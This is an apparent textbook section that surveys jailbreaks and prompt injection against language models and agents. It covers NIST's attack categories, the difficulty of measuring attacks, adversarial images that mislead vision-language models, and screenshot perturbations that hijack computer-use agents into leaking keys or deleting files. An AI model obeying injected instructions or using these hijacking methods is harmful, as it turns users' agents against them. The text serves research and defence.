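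### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In the 2025 NIST glossary, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on such systems mainly by who carries them out and why:

- Prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to instructions from someone more trusted, such as its designer. The model receives both through the same channel and may follow the wrong one.
- In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user.
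- In indirect prompt injection, a third party alters something that the system will read, such as a web page. The main user is often the victim.
- A jailbreak is an attack by the main user that is meant to get round restrictions on the model's output.
- Misuse enablement, NIST's term for misuse, means getting round technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use.

The table compares these with the narrow definition, in which a small change to an input produces a wrong label, and with the handbook's broad one.

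| Category | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | rarely | yes, if it works and breaking the owner's rules counts as failure |
| Direct prompt injection | rarely | yes, on the same conditions |
| Indirect prompt injection | only if the system assigns labels | yes, if it works |
| Misuse enablement | no | no, though an adversarial input may be the means |

Indirect prompt injection fits the broad definition best, because the attacker changed the original web page and the agent observed the result. Such an injection can also fit the narrow definition. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort job applications into "interview" and "reject", and an unqualified applicant adds a sentence addressed to the model. If the label changes to "interview", the edited application is an adversarial example, much like the spammers' added words, as long as the budget for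 changes allows a whole sentence.

Jailbreaks fit the handbook's definition less well. NIST defines a jailbreak by intent, so a failed attempt still counts, but a novelist's prompt that gets past a restriction by accident doesn't. The handbook's definition would exclude the failed attempt and include the novelist's prompt. It also requires a perturbation of an existing input, so a jailbreak written from scratch is hard to classify for the same reason as a spam image drawn from scratch.

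Misuse enablement is a goal that an attacker can reach without any special input. If a model's parameters are public, someone can retrain it until it stops refusing, which changes the model h but not the input x. A fraudster who asks an unrestricted model for a convincing email does not bypass any restrictions. The request is misuse in the everyday sense, but it is neither in NIST's category nor an adversarial input.

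### Harder to define, harder to measure

Rando and colleagues argue that the problems of securing language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classifiers.

Unlike an attack on an image classifier, which has to stay close to an original picture, a jailbreak can use any text of any length, because a reply that gives away dangerous knowledge is unacceptable whatever the user wrote. Researchers therefore have no common limit on the attacker's input to use when comparing attacks.

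Even "never produce this text" is a poor rule. Rando and colleagues point out that a user can ask a model to repeat a harmful passage she supplied herself. The model then produces forbidden text, but she learns nothing. Conversely, a user may be able to split a harmful request into harmless questions, so that each reply is acceptable alone, just as each of the three false distance readings was harmless to the braking car.

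Measurement is difficult too. People without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Companies update their models without saying so, which makes results hard to repeat. A defence can also achieve perfect safety by refusing every request, which makes the model useless.

One response is to have another language model judge the replies. Rando and colleagues object that many such judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, and that attackers can fool judges too. A subtler problem is that the measured success rate can be too low when a defence resembles its judge. Suppose 100 attacks produce harmful replies and the judge recognises 80 of them as harmful. If a defence with a similar filter blocks those 80 and the judge misses the other 20, the measured success rate is 0%, although 20% of the attacks worked.

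A better response is to test agents on fixed tasks where a program can check what happened. For example, if an attack aims to make the agent send an email, the program can check whether the agent sent it. Two of the paper's four authors, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, helped build one such suite of tasks, AgentDojo. Rando and colleagues accept that success can be measured precisely there, but note that new tasks take a lot of work to add and that the tools are simulated.

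Given this concession, their complaint about undefined success is strong for jailbreaks but weak for prompt injection against agents. Their complaint about unlimited inputs applies to both, because a test suite can only measure how an agent fares against attacks somebody has thought of. Rando and colleagues say that human experts still find stronger attacks on language models than automated searches do, so a good score is weak evidence about the worst case.

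They also argue that harmful outputs are hard to rule out because the same knowledge can take too many forms for anyone to list. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks are an easier problem than misread images, since a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, while a classifier has to label guacamole correctly and never label a cat as guacamole. They acknowledge that newer models seem harder to attack, but say that most still produce harmful replies under a determined attack.

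### Pictures that change a description

The old definition fits much better when a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes an altered photograph. There is an original image, a norm measures the change, and people agree on what the image shows.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describing an altered image of a panda as a dog, twelve years after GoogLeNet mistook a panda for a gibbon. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often the attack works. Zhao and colleagues report success rates for M-Attack-V2, which adds noise that people could sometimes see. The attacker designs the noise on other networks and so needs no access to the target model. Against three GPT-6 models, the attack succeeded at most 20% of the time when each pixel value could change by up to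 4/255 of its range, and 44% to 51% of the time when the limit was 8/255.

With 16/255, the result depends heavily on the grading. One measure counts how many keywords the model's description matched, from a list people had written for each target picture. The other uses an AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models attacked.

| An attack succeeds if | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
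|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of the keywords match | 69% | 70% | 99% |
| half of the keywords match | 50% | 48% | 88% |
| all of the keywords match | 20% | 16% | 48% |
| the AI judge accepts the match | 60% | 61% | 97% |

The same attack on GPT-6 Astra therefore succeeds 20% or 69% of the time, depending on what counts as success, even though the perturbation is well defined and there is no disagreement about what the original shows. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a classifier that outputs a single label. The figures may also understate how often the models made mistakes, because a description that fits neither the original nor the target counts as a failed attack but is still a mistake under the error-region definition.

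### Pictures that direct an agent

Some agents operate a computer by taking screenshots as input and producing keystrokes and commands. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) made such an agent write out one of two short programs chosen in advance. They did this by altering about a seventh of the screen, in part of a desktop background or a picture in a social media post, and limiting how much each pixel value could change (an l-infinity budget). One program exhausted the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website. An attack counted as successful only if the model reproduced the program exactly, so nobody had to judge the output.

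A picture designed for one screen and one task worked every time in that setting but never on a different screen. Pictures designed for 12 screens and 12 tasks also worked on new ones, every time when the model was set to output its most likely next word and 75% to 90% of the time when it was set to select words more randomly. Another picture, designed for three versions of the open model Llama 3.2, worked at least nine times in ten on each of them but failed on a fourth.

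M-Attack-V2 also works on commercial models that its designers could not inspect, perhaps because it is easier to make a model produce a rough description than an exact program. *MIRAGE* (2026), which attacks agents that use web pages, reports limited transfer to unseen models and attributes it partly to keeping the changes inconspicuous. Research on agents still uses the norm ball. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) uses a budget of 16/255, but applies it only to the one image on the page that the attacker controls.

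Writing a harmful command does no damage until something runs it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, followed the whole chain. Their model of an agent is a closed loop like that of the taxiing aircraft:

yₜ = M(altered screenshot, task, history), then aₜ = P(yₜ), then Eₜ₊₁ = T(Eₜ, aₜ)

The model M writes text y, the software P turns it into an action a, and the action changes the state E of the computer. The attack succeeds if the final state passes a test written beforehand. The test might check whether a private key has appeared in the attacker's folder, whether a folder of course notes is missing, or whether a network service has stopped.

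The tests covered 120 cases on each of five small open models. In each case, the agent visited a web page containing an altered picture while doing a harmless task. Each pixel in the picture could change by up to about 32 of 255 brightness steps.

| Model | Wrote the command | Issued it as an action | Changed the computer as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 67% | 56% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83% | 50% | 25% |
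| Qwen3.5-9B | 71% | 43% | 14% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79% | 50% | 7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS never did what the attacker wanted, though it would look like the most vulnerable model in a test that checked only its text. Some agents garbled the command, some kept inspecting the page, and others went back to their original task. The attack also depended on the picture's position. In a separate check, it worked in 11 of 12 trials with the picture in its intended place and in none of 96 with the picture shifted.

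The 20.3% figure could understate the danger. Liu and colleagues designed the pictures to produce certain text because they couldn't calculate gradients through the rest of the chain. Pictures designed around the whole chain might work better, as the redesigned stop signs did. But the figure could also be too high, because every harmless task already required the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands, which was the first step of every attack.

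### Dangerous states for a software agent

Radanliev and colleagues extend the threat model for agents to include attacks on more than the agent's observations. They distinguish a perceptual layer, where an attacker distorts what the agent observes, a cognitive layer, where the attacker targets its picture of the world or its goals, and an executive layer, where the attacker interferes with its actions. An altered screenshot is an attack on the perceptual layer. A false note in the agent's memory is an attack on the cognitive layer, though it is also an adversarial input if reading one's own notes counts as observation. A tampered tool that deletes a file when the agent asks to copy it is an attack on the executive layer, and it falls outside the handbook's definition for the same reason as an altered command to a motor.

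Radanliev and colleagues describe the cognitive and executive risks as hypotheses because researchers lack standard tests for them. In addition to single mistakes, they recommend measuring the drift in an agent's behaviour over many steps and its violations of safety constraints, which somebody must first write down.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) tries to identify the hazards of frontier AI with Leveson and Thomas's method. One hazard is that an agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, and the corresponding constraint is that it must not do so. Others are that the agent opens unauthorised communication channels or installs backdoors in a system.

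Some of these dangerous states can be tested as mechanically as a car's distance from an obstacle. For example, a automatic check can detect a private key in the attacker's folder. This state counts as dangerous even before anyone collects the key, just as running a stop sign does at an empty junction. Checking only whether the agent finishes its job can miss such a state. In one successful attack, the agent copied a file for the attacker and then continued the installation its user had requested.

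However, most cases also depend on permission. A collision is unsafe regardless of who wanted it, but a student may have asked the agent to delete last year's course notes, which leaves the computer in the same state as an attack that deleted them. Likewise, a £500 payment leaves the same balance whether it goes to a landlord or a thief, and even the recipient's name doesn't show whether the payment was unsafe unless we know whom the user meant to pay. The unsafe set U therefore has to contain pairs (s, r), where s is the state and r records what the user has authorised.

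An engineer can avoid some of this with blanket rules, such as no deletions outside one folder and no payments above £200. These rules make the agent safer but less useful, like a car that brakes early in case its sensor is wrong. Disclosure is harder to prevent with such rules. The hazard analysis also lists sensitive data hidden in seemingly harmless output. A program that looks for the original wording would miss it, and nobody can take the data back once it has been disclosed.

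Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action, so that an altered picture can't reach it. The checker should stop an agent that opens a strange website while it is supposed to be editing a spreadsheet. But if the request was "answer the email on my screen", the checker can't tell a proper reply from one that discloses information it shouldn't without reading the email, which the attacker may have written. The agent could ask the user to approve the reply. That makes the user part of the system, like the driver supervising Autopilot. Whether the altered email leads to a dangerous state depends on how carefully the user reads.
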